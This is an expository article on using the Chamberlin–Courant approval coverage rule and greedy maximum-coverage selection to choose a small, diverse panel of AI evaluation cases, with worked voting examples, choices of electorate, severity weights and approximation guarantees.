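# Choosing a Small Panel of AI Test Cases with the Chamberlin–Courant Coverage Rule

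## What is the Chamberlin–Courant rule, and how could it choose test cases?

The Chamberlin–Courant rule is a method of electing a committee. It judges each possible committee by how well voters are represented by the member who suits them best. John Chamberlin and Paul Courant of the University of Michigan published it in 1983 as a way of implementing proportional representation. In its simplest form, voters only mark which candidates they find acceptable, and the rule elects the committee that gives the most voters at least one acceptable member. The candidates don't have to be people. Later writers on voting have used the rule, or close relatives of it, to think about search results, shop displays and in-flight films, and it could in principle pick a small set of tests for an AI model.

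A team that studies how a language model fails may have thousands of evaluation cases. An evaluation case is one test item (a prompt, a task, or a staged scenario) that someone runs on the model and grades. Running every case costs money, and a person who wants to understand the failures rather than just count them can perhaps read only a few dozen answers carefully. So the team wants to choose a panel from this large case pool, meaning a small number k of cases that differ in the failures they reveal.

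A panel drawn at random reproduces any clusters in the pool. *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (2026) describes this problem in benchmarks, the standard test collections developers use to compare models. Prompts that are close in meaning use up the testing budget on similar content. They also tend to share a category and a level of difficulty, so crowded regions count more in the overall score. Choosing the cases that models fail most often is no better, because if fifty of them expose the same arithmetic error, the panel fills up with tests for that error. Whole benchmarks overlap too. In *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, Smola (2026) found scores so strongly correlated that a few well-chosen benchmarks largely determine the rest. But both papers aim to approximate the full results with fewer tests, which is a different goal from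 finding distinct failures. A panel may predict a model's average very well and still miss an uncommon failure that hardly affects the average.

### One good representative per voter

In *Representative Deliberations and Representative Decisions*, Chamberlin and Courant (1983) began by complaining that social choice theory, the formal study of collective decisions, had barely studied representation. They held that proportional representation is distinctive because it aims to make deliberations representative as well as decisions, and they defined a representative with debate in mind.

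Hinz (2022), in *Proportional representation*, reconstructs Chamberlin and Courant's argument. Their ideal is direct democracy, where everyone may speak, but people stay quiet until the vote if someone has already stated their view. Each view therefore needs to be stated only once, however many people hold it. From this, Chamberlin and Courant concluded that each voter has a claim to one representative, who should represent them as well as possible. How well a committee represents a voter therefore depends only on that representative, not on the other members.

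To measure how well, they adapted the Borda count, a scoring method in which voters rank all the candidates and each place in the ranking earns one point more than the place below it. Under the ordinary Borda rule every candidate collects points from every voter. Under the 1983 rule a committee collects from each voter only the points of its highest-ranked member on that voter's ballot:

score(W) = sum, over all voters i, of the largest bᵢ(c) among the members c of W

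Here W is the committee and bᵢ(c) is the number of Borda points candidate c gets from voter i's ranking. The committee of the required size with the highest total wins.

Hinz works through an election with three candidates, two seats and 1,000 voters. Of these, 220 rank a first, b second and c third, and the other 780 rank b first, c second and a third. A first place earns three points, a second place two and a third place one. The committee {a, b} contains every voter's first choice and wins with 220 × 3 + 780 × 3 = 3,000 points. The committee {b, c} scores 220 × 2 + 780 × 3 = 2,780, and {a, c} scores 2,220.

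Choosing the two candidates with the highest individual Borda totals would give a different pair, b and c, since b has 2,780 points, c has 1,780 and a has 1,440. But b already represents the 780, so on Chamberlin and Courant's view a second member for the same people adds nothing to the debate, while 220 people lose their favourite.

If one member represents 220 voters and another represents 780, giving them equal votes is a poor way to make decisions. Chamberlin and Courant therefore proposed weighting each member's vote by the number of voters he or she represents, so that b outvotes a by 780 to 220 and the majority still prevails. In testing, too, the rule chooses which views are represented, but deciding how much each should count requires separate numbers. A team can use a panel chosen this way to show that a model makes some kind of error, but not to estimate how often.

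### Approval ballots and the coverage score

Ranking every candidate is a lot of work for a voter. In an approval election, each voter instead names any number of acceptable candidates, and the approval form of the Chamberlin–Courant rule scores a committee by how many voters approve at least one of its members. Thorvald Thiele, a Danish astronomer and mathematician, suggested this form in 1895. Lackner and Skowron (2020), in *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences*, credit Chamberlin and Courant with introducing the rule independently, in a different context. *Axiomatic characterizations of consistent approval-based committee choice rules* (2021) describes their 1983 rule only as a very similar one, for rankings.

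Thiele supposed that a voter who sees x approved candidates elected gets satisfaction f(x), and that the right f depends on the purpose of the election. *Phragmén's and Thiele's election methods* (2016) recounts that he chose f(x) = x for a governing body, where each further member matters as much as the first. For a committee meant to investigate an issue comprehensively, he saw no point in having several people of the same opinion, so he set f(0) = 0 and f(x) = 1 for every x from 1 upwards. This is the approval form of the Chamberlin–Courant rule. The survey finds this version "more interesting mathematically than for practical applications", which may be fair for elections. But a test panel has a similar purpose to Thiele's investigating committee, so his reason for this version carries over to testing more easily than his reason for f(x) = x.

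For the exact definition, write A(i) for the set of candidates that voter i approves, W for the committee and n for the number of voters. Lindeboom, Grossi and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots*, define the score of a committee as the share of voters who have an approved member:

CC(W) = (1/n) × (the number of voters i for whom A(i) ∩ W is not empty)

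The set A(i) ∩ W contains the committee members whom voter i approves. If it is not empty, the voter counts once, however many members it contains. The coverage score is the number of voters counted, divided by n. One can also report the count without dividing by n, or give the voters unequal weights and add up the weights of those with a representative. Skowron and Faliszewski (2018), in *Approximating the MaxCover Problem with Bounded Frequencies in FPT Time*, instead minimise the number of voters who approve nobody on the committee, which gives the same winning committees.

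Computer scientists call this problem maximum coverage. Given a set of elements, a family of its subsets, and a number k, the task is to choose k of the subsets so that their union is as large as possible. In an election, the elements are the voters, and each candidate c corresponds to the set N(c) of voters who approve c. A voter has an approved member on the committee exactly when the voter belongs to N(c) for some member c, so the number of voters with a representative is the size of the union of the members' sets. A committee therefore wins the election if and only if its sets solve the coverage problem, and every theorem about maximum coverage, including those about fast approximate methods, applies directly to the voting rule.

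### Excellence, diversity and proportionality

*Multiwinner Voting* (Faliszewski, Skowron and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes three aims for electing a committee. The first is individual excellence, as when judges pick finalists. Each candidate is judged separately, so two very similar candidates should both get in or both stay out. The second is proportional representation, as in a parliament, where each member should represent an equally large share of the voters, so bigger groups get more seats. The third is diversity, where two very similar candidates should never both get a seat. The paper gives the example of fire stations, where the city centre is the best site for a single station but a bad place to put all of them. The Chamberlin–Courant rule promotes diversity because a new member counts only for voters whom no other member already serves, so a near copy of an existing member adds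 almost nothing. *An Experimental Comparison of Multiwinner Voting Rules on Approval Elections* (2024) also gives it as an example of a rule designed for diversity.

A small election from Lackner and Skowron shows how maximizing approvals, proportionality and coverage can lead to different committees. There are 100 voters and three seats. 66 voters approve a, b and c, 33 approve only d, and one approves only e. Counting approvals elects {a, b, c} and leaves 34 voters without a candidate they approve. The committee {a, b, d} is more proportional, since it gives two-thirds of the seats to roughly two-thirds of the voters. The Chamberlin–Courant rule ranks {a, d, e} above both because it covers all 100 voters, even though it gives a third of the seats to a single voter.

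That may be useful to a test team, though many people would call it a fault in a parliament, because an ordinary sample is likely to miss a kind of failure that only one case in the pool can reveal. Its usefulness depends on whether that failure belongs on the list. If the list contains trivial categories, the rule will choose cases to cover them as readily as serious ones, unless the team weights the categories.

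Whether ballots should be approvals or rankings also depends on the use. Faliszewski and colleagues give the example of an airline choosing films for its passengers. The approval form of the rule fits if each passenger has a set of good films and is content with any one of them. The Borda form fits better if a passenger's enjoyment falls steadily from the favourite film downwards. For kinds of AI failure, the approval form is suitable at least as a first approximation, because a test case either can reveal a given kind of failure or cannot. Some cases will reveal it more reliably than others, and facility location, a graded version of coverage, can account for that.

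### From voters to failure categories

An existing use fairly close to testing is summarizing online debates. Lindeboom and colleagues study platforms such as Polis, where users post statements and mark which of other people's they support. An algorithm then picks a few statements to represent the whole discussion. The candidates in this use are already pieces of text, though the voters are still people.

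In the basic set-up for a test panel, failure categories take the place of voters. A failure category is a named kind of error that a model can make, such as inventing a source or abandoning a correct answer when the user objects. (Real users or earlier models could also serve as the voters.) An approval is a yes-or-no mark for whether a given case can reveal a given failure, and somebody has to supply these marks before selection can begin. The remaining terms translate as follows.

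| In an election | In maximum coverage | In evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Voter | Element | Failure category |
| Candidate | Subset | Evaluation case |
| Approval of a candidate | Membership of an element in a subset | Mark that the case can reveal the failure |
| All the ballots together | The family of subsets | Approval table |
| Committee of k members | Choice of k subsets | Panel of k cases |
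| Number of voters with an approved member | Size of the union | Coverage score: number of failure categories the panel can reveal |

Lackner and Skowron point out that a blank on an approval ballot is ambiguous, since the voter may be neutral about the candidate or opposed. An approval table avoids this ambiguity because a blank only means that the case cannot reveal the failure. However, voters cannot use an approval ballot to say that two candidates would work well together, and the table has the same limitation. Some failures show up only when two cases are compared, for example when a model gives different answers to one question in two wordings. Neither prompt would be marked for inconsistency by itself, but the team can join the two into one evaluation case before filling in the table.

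Suppose a team has twelve failure categories, numbered 1 to 12, and a pool of five cases, A to E. A tick marks an approval.

| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | | | | | 6 |
| B | | | | | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 6 |
| C | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | | 7 |
| D | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | | | 7 |
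| E | | | | | ✓ | | | | | | ✓ | | 2 |

Suppose the team can choose only two cases (k = 2). Cases C and D reveal seven failures each, more than any other case, so a team that ranks cases individually will choose them. A team that adds up the ticks for each pair will also prefer C and D to A and B, by fourteen to twelve. But C and D share six of their seven failures (1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 8), so together they cover only eight categories and miss 5, 6, 11 and 12. Cases A and B reveal only six failures each but have none in common, so they cover all twelve categories. The Chamberlin–Courant rule therefore selects A and B. They cover the most categories of the ten possible pairs, and the next best, B with C and B with D, cover ten.

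Ten pairs are easy to compare by hand, but Thiele already recognized that larger elections are harder. He gave the example of 30 candidates for 10 seats, which allows 30,045,015 committees. A pool of 1,000 cases allows about 2.6 × 10²³ panels of ten. A team with a pool that large would more likely use greedy selection, which builds the panel one case at a time and always adds the case that covers the most new categories. Skowron and Faliszewski cite a guarantee that this method's coverage score is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score.

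## Who or what should the voters be?

Before using the Chamberlin–Courant rule, a team has to decide who votes and what counts as approving a case. These decisions can change which panel the rule picks from the same pool. Suppose a team has logged 100 failures of a model, sorted them into five categories, and written three cases, P, Q and R.

| Failure category | Recorded failures | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
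| Wrong arithmetic | 60 | ✓ | | |
| Invented source | 25 | ✓ | | |
| Broken output format | 12 | | ✓ | |
| Giving in to a false objection | 2 | | | ✓ |
| Leaking private data | 1 | | | ✓ |

The panel has room for two cases. If the five categories vote, P and R win because they cover four categories, while each of the other two pairs covers three. If the 100 recorded failures vote instead, each approving the cases that reveal its category, P and Q win. They cover 97 failures, while P and R cover 88 and Q and R cover 15. However, P and Q do not test for leaking private data.

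At least five electorates make some sense for a test panel.

| Voters | A voter approves a case if | What the panel then achieves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure categories | the case can reveal that kind of error | Tests as many kinds of error as possible | The result depends on how the team divided up the list |
| Recorded failures | the case reproduces the same error | Accounts for as much of the failure log as possible | Common errors outvote rare ones |
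| Earlier models | the model fails the case | Catches as many of the models as possible in some failure | One very hard case can satisfy every voter |
| All cases in the pool | the two cases are similar | Gives most of the pool a close match | Crowded topics get more votes, and similar cases may reveal different failures |
| People affected by the system | the case tests something that matters to them | Tests at least one concern of as many people as possible | People cannot vote about failures they never notice |

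### Failure categories and recorded failures

Voting theory has a precedent for treating abstract categories as voters. *The Complexity of Multiwinner Voting Rules with Variable Number of Winners* (2017) describes an expert who must choose one item using several criteria. Each criterion acts as a voter that approves the items satisfying it, and the election produces a shortlist for the expert. Each item on the shortlist should meet all or nearly all the criteria. A test panel needs less, since its cases only have to reveal the failures collectively.

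When the voters are failure categories, a leak that happened once counts as much as an arithmetic error that happened sixty times. That suits a team looking for distinct kinds of failure, but the team can change the winning panel by redefining the categories. If it splits "broken output format" into missing fields, wrong date format and invalid tables, and Q can reveal all three, then P and Q cover five categories while P and R still cover four.

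If the voters are recorded failures, each one is an event that somebody observed, but someone still has to judge when another case would reproduce the same error. If each record approves only the case in which it occurred, and each failed case produced one record, every panel of k failed cases covers exactly k voters, so the rule cannot choose among those panels.

*ProbeLLM* (2026) describes an automated search for language-model failures. It distinguishes a failure case, which is a single wrong answer, from a failure mode, a recurring pattern of failures with a common mechanism or cause. The search rewards both finding many distinct modes and collecting enough examples to support each one. If the voters are recorded failures, each case gets a vote, so a mode with many recorded examples gets many votes. This may be right for checking whether a repaired model still makes the mistakes its users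 met most often, but it is a poor way to look for rare failures. The number of votes a mode gets also depends on where people looked for failures.

### Weights for severity

A team that wants neither equal votes nor votes by frequency can give each voter i a weight wᵢ. The coverage score becomes the total weight of the voters with an approved case in the panel:

score(W) = sum, over all voters i for whom A(i) ∩ W is not empty, of wᵢ

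A voter with a weight of 60 has the same effect as 60 identical voters with a weight of 1 each. So using recorded failures as voters, as above, is equivalent to using categories as voters and weighting each by its frequency. Another option is to weight categories by severity alone, or by frequency times severity, which gives a rough measure of total harm.

If the leak among the 100 recorded failures has a severity of s and every other failure has a severity of 1, P and Q still score 97, because neither reveals the leak. P and R score 60 + 25 + 2 + s, or 87 + s. If s is greater than 10, P and R win and the panel tests for leaks. The team therefore only has to decide whether one leak is worse than ten ordinary failures, and doesn't need an exact figure for the harm of a leak.

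Only the ratios between weights matter, since doubling them all doubles every panel's score. If one category weighs more than all the others together, and some case in the pool can reveal it, every winning panel will contain such a case, because any panel without one scores less. But no severity weight, however large, can ensure thorough testing for a category such as leaks, because the first case that reveals a leak adds the full weight to the score and a second adds nothing more for that category.

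### When each case reveals only one category

In many test collections, each item belongs to a single category. If every case in the pool reveals exactly one failure category, the team doesn't need a voting rule.

This is because a panel of k cases can cover at most k categories. If at least k categories have a case in the pool, and their weights are w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ w₃ and so on, the panel's score cannot exceed w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ. Taking one case from each of the k heaviest of these categories gives exactly that score, so no other panel of k cases can beat it.

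Greedy selection also finds this panel. A case from a category already in the panel has a marginal gain of zero, and any other case has a marginal gain equal to its category's weight, so the method takes one case from each category in descending order of weight. This gives the best possible score, so the weaker guarantee of about 63% is irrelevant here. If there are fewer than k categories, greedy selection covers them all, and the remaining places don't affect the score. If the weights are equal, all sets of k categories score the same, and the rule doesn't determine which categories to leave out.

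This amounts to sorting a list into groups and drawing from each, which statisticians call stratified selection. The Chamberlin–Courant rule adds nothing to it here. *FailureScope* (2026), which presents a method for diagnosing the weaknesses of language models, uses a version of stratified selection. It groups difficult tasks into clusters, takes at least three from each, and allocates the rest of the budget in proportion to cluster size.

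The rule can matter only when cases reveal several categories, but that alone is not enough. P and R reveal two categories each, but no two of the three cases share a category, so the team could have just picked the two cases with the highest total weights. The choice becomes hard when cases share some categories and differ in others. In the earlier pool of twelve categories, for example, cases C and D had the highest individual totals but overlapped too much to make a good pair. A team can first check for this by counting the cases with more than one mark in the approval table. Long tasks with many steps will probably have more marks than short factual questions.

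### Earlier models

Teams often already have a table showing which models failed which cases. If the models are the voters and each approves the cases it fails, this table records their approvals without anyone having to judge the cases. *FailureScope* has the data needed for such an election. It keeps the 1,253 tasks that at least one leading model fails and describes each by its meaning and by which models pass and fail it. However, it uses these descriptions to cluster the tasks rather than to hold an election.

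If the models are the voters and each votes for the cases it fails, a single case that every model fails covers the whole electorate, and the other k − 1 places on the panel could go to any other cases. Models may also fail that case for unrelated reasons, such as one misreading the question and another making an algebra mistake, and their ballots would look the same.

One fix is to give a vote to each pair of a model and a failure category. With 18 models and 12 categories there would be 216 voters, and the pair (model 7, invented source) would approve the cases on which model 7 invented a source. A single hard case could then satisfy every voter only if every model showed every kind of failure on it. However, graders would have to record how each model failed as well as whether it did. Related models would also still tend to vote together, so a developer with six models in the table would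 have more influence than a developer with one.

### All the cases in the pool, and facility location

If a team has no failures to work from, it can treat every case in the pool as both a voter and a candidate, with each case approving the cases that resemble it. Elections where the voters are also the candidates are not unusual. Lackner and Skowron mention blockchain systems, whose users choose validators from among themselves.

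Resemblance comes in degrees, so a yes-or-no ballot throws information away. Facility location is the graded form of coverage. Each voter is credited with its best match in the panel:

FL(W) = sum, over all voters i, of the largest s(i, c) among the members c of W

Here s(i, c) is a nonnegative number that measures how well case c serves voter i. Smola explains that the name comes from a planning problem in which only a few sites can open and each customer should have one nearby. If s(i, c) is 1 when voter i approves case c and 0 otherwise, the formula gives the ordinary coverage score.

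The formula also has the same form as Chamberlin and Courant's original 1983 rule, with s(i, c) replacing the Borda points that voter i's ranking gives candidate c. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) defines the rule for any fixed list of points by rank, such as Borda points. If the top t places each get 1 point and the rest get 0, the rule becomes the approval form for voters who approve exactly t candidates.

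Munagala, Shen and Wang (2021), in *Optimal Algorithms for Multiwinner Elections and the Chamberlin-Courant Rule*, take each voter's rank for their favourite committee member, with 1 as the top, and minimise the average of those ranks. With m candidates, a rank of r is worth m + 1 − r Borda points, so the same committees win as when Borda points are maximised. If distances replace the ranks, the task becomes the k-medians problem of placing k centres to minimise the average distance to the nearest one. The 1983 rule is therefore similar to facility location, but it uses voters' rankings of the candidates instead of distances.

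Facility location also works with failure categories as voters. For each category, s could be the fraction of runs in which a case triggers the failure, so a case that makes a model invent a source in seven runs out of ten would get 0.7. Because only the best match counts, two cases that each trigger the failure half the time score 0.5 together, although running both would reveal it three times out of four if the runs were independent.

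Graded matches have another drawback. Suppose one new case would raise the best match of four voters from 0.6 to 0.9, and another would raise a single voter's from 0 to 1. The first adds 1.2 to the score and the second adds 1, so greedy selection picks the first and leaves the fifth voter with no match. If ballots were yes-or-no and a match of 0.6 counted as approval, the first case would add nothing and greedy selection would pick the second. A team worried about missing a kind of failure altogether therefore has a good reason to keep yes-or-no ballots.

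In *Coresets Before Score Sets*, Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) used the same 61,498 prompts, drawn from 35 benchmarks, as both voters and candidates. They joined each prompt to its reference answer or grading information, used a language model to convert the combined text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and measured similarity by the angle between embeddings. They set negative similarities to zero.

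The first difficulty for Yao and colleagues was that almost every prompt resembled every other to some extent. One well-placed prompt could represent most of the pool, so the first few choices collected nearly all the available score, and the marginal gains then fell by several orders of magnitude. To prevent this, they let each of the n voters keep only its αn/k most similar prompts, rounded up, and set its similarity to the rest to zero. With α = 1 and a panel of 200, each voter keeps 308 prompts. If similarity is roughly mutual, each prompt at this setting also has about n/k supporters, and k well-separated prompts could just about cover the pool. Smaller values of α left prompts with so few supporters, and so little overlap, that all had nearly the same marginal gain and the order of selection became largely arbitrary. Larger values brought the original problem back. Yao and colleagues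 tuned α using the scores of models set aside for the purpose, so they needed some test results to set it.

They also set the similarity between prompts from different benchmarks to zero, to stop the selection from concentrating on one benchmark. The benchmarks still have unequal numbers of votes. MMLU-Pro, a large knowledge test, supplied 12,032 prompts, almost a fifth of the electorate. With 80 prompts, the method estimated models' overall scores with an average relative error of 5.0%, against 8.4% for random selection. That is good evidence that similarity ballots can summarise a pool, but much weaker evidence that they find distinct failures, because two sums with different numbers can look almost identical even when the model gets only one of them wrong.

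### People affected by the system

The remaining option is to use human voters. A nurse might approve cases about dosage and a student cases about invented references, and the rule would seek a panel in which as many people as possible approve at least one case. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows why such an electorate needs individual ballots. It studies LMArena, a site where users compare answers from two unnamed models and their choices are combined into a single ranking. The users are the voters and the models are the candidates.

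In their example, there are six models, a to f. In one population, 60% of users rank them from a to f and 40% rank them from f to a. In another, ten equal groups each have a different ranking, and every user's favourite is a, b or c. Both populations produce the same percentages in every comparison between two models, so a ranking based on those percentages puts a, b and c on top in both. That top three serves the second population well, but it contains the three models that 40% of the first population like least.

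Haghtalab and colleagues therefore ask for local stability, which means that at most 1/k of users may prefer any given unchosen model to all k chosen models. In the first population, 40% prefer f to a, b and c, which is more than the limit of one third. In a simulation based on LMArena data, with 20 models and groups of users formed from prompt categories, LMArena's ranking method violated this condition for the top four and top five when users within each group had very similar preferences. Two alternative methods met it at every list length. Local stability protects large groups, whereas the Chamberlin–Courant rule counts every represented voter equally, but applying either requires knowing which voters share a preference. A team that asks users what to test should therefore keep each person's answers together, because totals for each case would hide a neglected minority.

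Peters (2024), in *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar point about training. If 60% of the people rating a model's answers dislike emojis, a majority vote on each prompt removes emojis everywhere. A proportional method that tracked each rater across prompts would include emojis in about 40% of answers. Peters also proposes proportional voting for merging the outputs of several models and for automated decisions on people's behalf, but not for choosing tests.

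*Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) studies the human election most like choosing a test panel, which is the choice of questions at a deliberative poll. Members of the public discuss an issue in small groups and propose questions for a panel of experts, but there is time for only a few. De and colleagues had no ratings of the questions, so they estimated how much a participant would value a question from its similarity to the one that participant had proposed. As in facility location, only the best match on the final list counted. Each proposed question acted as a voter, so here too the voters and the candidates were the same pool.

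They tested the lists for justified representation, a fairness condition. With n voters, k places on the list and yes-or-no ballots, it requires that whenever at least n/k voters all approve the same candidate, at least one of them approves a candidate on the list. In the graded version, a list fails if there is a group of at least n/k voters and an unasked question that suits every member better than the list suits any member. The moderators' lists failed in six of 12 sessions. In one session with 293 proposed questions and 11 places, n/k was about 27. The largest neglected group had about 60 voters under the moderator's list, about 34 under an average random list, and 7 under the list an optimisation program chose.

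De and colleagues also had GPT-4o, a language model, write new questions summarising the proposals. The best of its 100 lists did better than the optimised selection in three sessions, equally well in three and worse in six. A test team could also write new cases when its pool serves some voters badly, though these might not do better than a careful selection from the existing pool.

Participants in a poll know what they want to ask, but users of an AI model are less able to judge its tests. Someone who believes an invented source, for example, will never ask for a case about invented sources. It may work better to have specialists mark which failures each case reveals, and to ask the people affected how much each failure would harm them. Their answers can then supply the severity weights.

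### The nearest published elections

No published study seems to have used failure categories as approval voters to elect evaluation cases. *FailureScope* has a similar purpose, since it chooses individual tasks to expose different weaknesses, but it selects them using a quota for each cluster. Yao and colleagues use evaluation cases as candidates and a closely related score, but their voters are prompts rather than failure categories.

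*Efficient Ensemble Selection from Binary and Pairwise Feedback* (Neoh, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses the approval form of the rule but reverses the roles, so tasks vote for the models that solve them and the winners form a team. Other work selects something larger than a case. *Metritocracy* (2025) chooses metrics that represent a larger set. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) applies greedy selection to benchmarks and reaches 90% coverage with seven of them, but it measures coverage mathematically across a space of abilities, not against a list of named failures.

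## How close does greedy selection come to the best panel?

Once a team has decided who votes and filled in the approval table, finding the best panel is a computational problem. For a large pool, the obvious method is greedy selection. It can miss the best panel, as it does in the twelve-category example, but a theorem from 1978 limits how far its panel can fall short of the best one.

### The method, step by step

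Greedy selection builds a panel of k cases as follows.

1. Start with an empty panel.
2. For each case outside the panel, count the failure categories that it can reveal and the panel so far cannot. This count is the case's marginal gain.
3. Add the case with the largest marginal gain. If several cases tie, add any one of them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the panel has k cases.

If the categories have weights, step 2 adds up the weights instead of counting the categories. Each round goes through the approval table once, so choosing ten cases from a pool of 1,000 with 12 categories takes at most 120,000 look-ups.

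In the earlier pool of five cases, A and B each reveal six categories, with none in common. C and D each reveal seven and share six of them. E reveals two. These are the marginal gains in each round:

| Round | A | B | C | D | E | Case added | Categories covered so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 2 | C | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | – | 1 | 2 | B | 10 |
| 3 | 2 | – | – | 0 | 1 | A | 12 |

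C and D tie in the first round, and C takes the place in the table. With two places, greedy selection ends with C and B, which cover ten categories and miss categories 5 and 6. Starting with D leads to D and B, which also cover ten. The best pair, A and B, covers all twelve.

A third pick, A, completes the cover. A and B now cover everything without C, but greedy selection never removes a case. A team could check for redundant cases at the end and replace C with another case.

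The best single case in this pool is C or D, but the best pair contains neither, so no method that only adds cases could find the best panel of every size. But the greedy panel for a smaller k is always part of the greedy panel for a larger k, a useful property that Munagala and colleagues call committee monotonicity. A team that gets money for five more tests can add five cases and keep all its earlier results.

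### Why greedy selection cannot do very badly

The guarantee depends on two properties of the coverage score. The score is monotone, which means that adding a case never lowers it. It is also submodular, which means that a case never adds more to a larger panel than to a smaller panel contained in it. Skowron (2015), in *FPT Approximation Schemes for Maximizing Submodular Functions*, gives the condition in this form, where f is the score:

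f(S ∪ {c}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {c}) − f(T), whenever S is part of T and c is not in T

Coverage satisfies it because T covers every category that S covers, so any category that c adds to T is also one that it adds to S. In the example, B adds six categories to an empty panel, three to a panel containing C, and two to a panel containing C and D.

The proof compares greedy selection with the best panel at every step. Let OPT be the number of categories that the best panel of k cases covers, and suppose that greedy selection has covered g categories so far. The best panel then covers at least OPT − g categories that greedy selection has not. Its k cases cover these between them, so at least one case must cover (OPT − g)/k or more of them. Greedy selection adds whichever case covers the most new categories, so its next choice gains at least (OPT − g)/k.

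Each round therefore closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to OPT. The gap is OPT at the start, at most (1 − 1/k) × OPT after one round, and at most (1 − 1/k)² × OPT after two. After k rounds it is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ × OPT, so

greedy score ≥ [1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ] × OPT

In the example with two places, the gap starts at 12. The first pick must close at least half of it, or six, and C closes seven. That leaves five, so the second pick must close at least 2.5, which rounds up to three because categories are counted whole. B closes three.

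| Panel size k | Share of the best score that greedy selection always reaches |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.704 |
| 5 | 0.672 |
| 10 | 0.651 |
| Limit for large k | 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.632 |

As k grows, (1 − 1/k)ᵏ rises towards 1/e, where e is about 2.718, so the guarantee falls towards 63% but never drops below it.

Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher (1978), in *An analysis of approximations for maximizing submodular set functions—I*, proved the guarantee for monotone submodular scores in general, so it also holds for weighted coverage and facility location, provided that an empty panel scores zero. The argument is nearly the same. By submodularity, adding the whole best panel to the current one would raise the score by no more than the sum of the k cases' separate marginal gains, so one of those gains must be at least 1/k of the gap.

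Greedy selection can do as badly as the formula allows. For example, a panel of two could be chosen from three cases that reveal four categories: X reveals 1 and 2, Y reveals 3 and 4, and Z reveals 1 and 3. All three cases tie in the first round. If greedy selection picks Z, either of the others adds only one category, so the pair covers three of the four, exactly 75%. Trying different ways of breaking ties would help here, but greedy selection can also fall short without a tie. If each category were replaced by a hundred and Z also revealed one category that no other case does, greedy selection would pick Z first. Its pair would then cover 301 categories, while the best pair would cover 400.

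Ranking cases individually is riskier than greedy selection. In the twelve-category pool, it picks C and D, which together cover eight categories. That is 67% of the best score, below the 75% that any greedy pair must reach. If the pool has k copies of its largest case, ranking may fill a panel of k cases with those copies, and the panel may then cover as little as 1/k of what the best panel would.

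### The guarantee is weaker for missed failures

The 63% is a share of the best panel's score, and the best panel may itself leave much uncovered. Suppose there are 100 failure categories and the best panel of ten covers 60 of them. For a panel of ten, greedy selection is guaranteed at least 65.1% of the best score. That is 39.06 categories here, so the greedy panel must cover at least 40.

The guarantee also limits only how much coverage is lost, not by what factor the number of missed categories grows. If the best panel of ten covers 95 of the 100 categories and misses five, a greedy panel could cover 62 and miss 38 and still meet the guarantee. Skowron and Faliszewski treat minimising the number of uncovered voters as a separate approximation problem for this reason. In the twelve-category example, the best pair misses no categories and the greedy pair misses two, so there is no finite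 ratio between the two counts.

That is a weak guarantee for a team mainly worried about failures its tests don't cover. But it describes the worst possible pool, and the team can find out more about its own pool.

### Checking a finished panel

After a run, the marginal gains give an upper limit on the best score. Take any panel W, and add up the k largest marginal gains among the cases outside it. Then

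OPT ≤ f(W) + (the sum of the k largest marginal gains at W)

Adding the whole best panel to W would give a score of at least OPT. It would raise f(W) by at most the sum of the marginal gains of the panel's k members, which is at most the sum of the k largest marginal gains.

In the example with k = 2, the empty panel gives a limit of 0 + 7 + 7 = 14. Once C is in the panel, the two largest gains are 3 and 2, so the limit is 7 + 3 + 2 = 12. After B joins, the gains are 2 and 1, and the limit is 10 + 2 + 1 = 13. All three limits are valid, so the team can use the smallest. No pair covers more than 12 categories, so the team knows that C and B reach at least 10/12, or 83%, of the best possible score, even if it never finds the best pair, A and B.

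The check takes almost no extra computation, because greedy selection already computes nearly all the gains. It also works for panels chosen in other ways, even by hand. For C and D, the limit is 8 + 2 + 2 = 12, so the pair reaches at least 67% of the best possible score. If the limit is far above the panel's score, the team can't tell whether the panel is poor or the limit is loose.

### How many cases are enough to cover everything?

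A team may prefer to set a coverage target and ask how many cases it needs to reach it. The same proof applies because it works for any number of greedy picks. It shows that t greedy picks cover at least 1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵗ of what the best panel of k covers. Twenty greedy picks cover at least 87.8% of what the best panel of ten covers, and thirty cover at least 95.7%. When extra cases take little effort to run, adding a few may be easier than searching for a better panel.

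If some panel of k cases covers all n categories, at most n × (1 − 1/k)ᵗ categories remain uncovered after t greedy picks. Once t reaches k × ln n, where ln is the natural logarithm, this bound is below one, so no categories remain uncovered. For example, if ten cases could cover 100 categories, greedy selection needs at most 47. For the twelve-category pool, where two cases are enough, the bound is five picks, and greedy selection took three.

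Computer scientists call this problem set cover. The logarithmic bound looks worse than the 63% guarantee, but most of the extra picks go to covering the last few categories.

### Could another fast method do better?

An easy improvement is to try several starting points. Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978), in *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*, studied methods that try every possible set of q opening picks, complete each one greedily and keep the best result. The guarantee becomes

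1 − ((k − q)/k) × ((k − q − 1)/(k − q))^(k − q)

With q = 0, the formula gives the ordinary greedy guarantee. For a panel of ten, the guarantee rises from 65.1% to 68.8% with q = 1 and to 72.5% with q = 2. For a pool of 1,000 cases, this takes 1,000 greedy runs with q = 1 and about 500,000 with q = 2. With k = 2 and q = 1, the formula gives 100%, because the method tries every case with its best partner. In the example, one run would start from A, add B and find the best pair.

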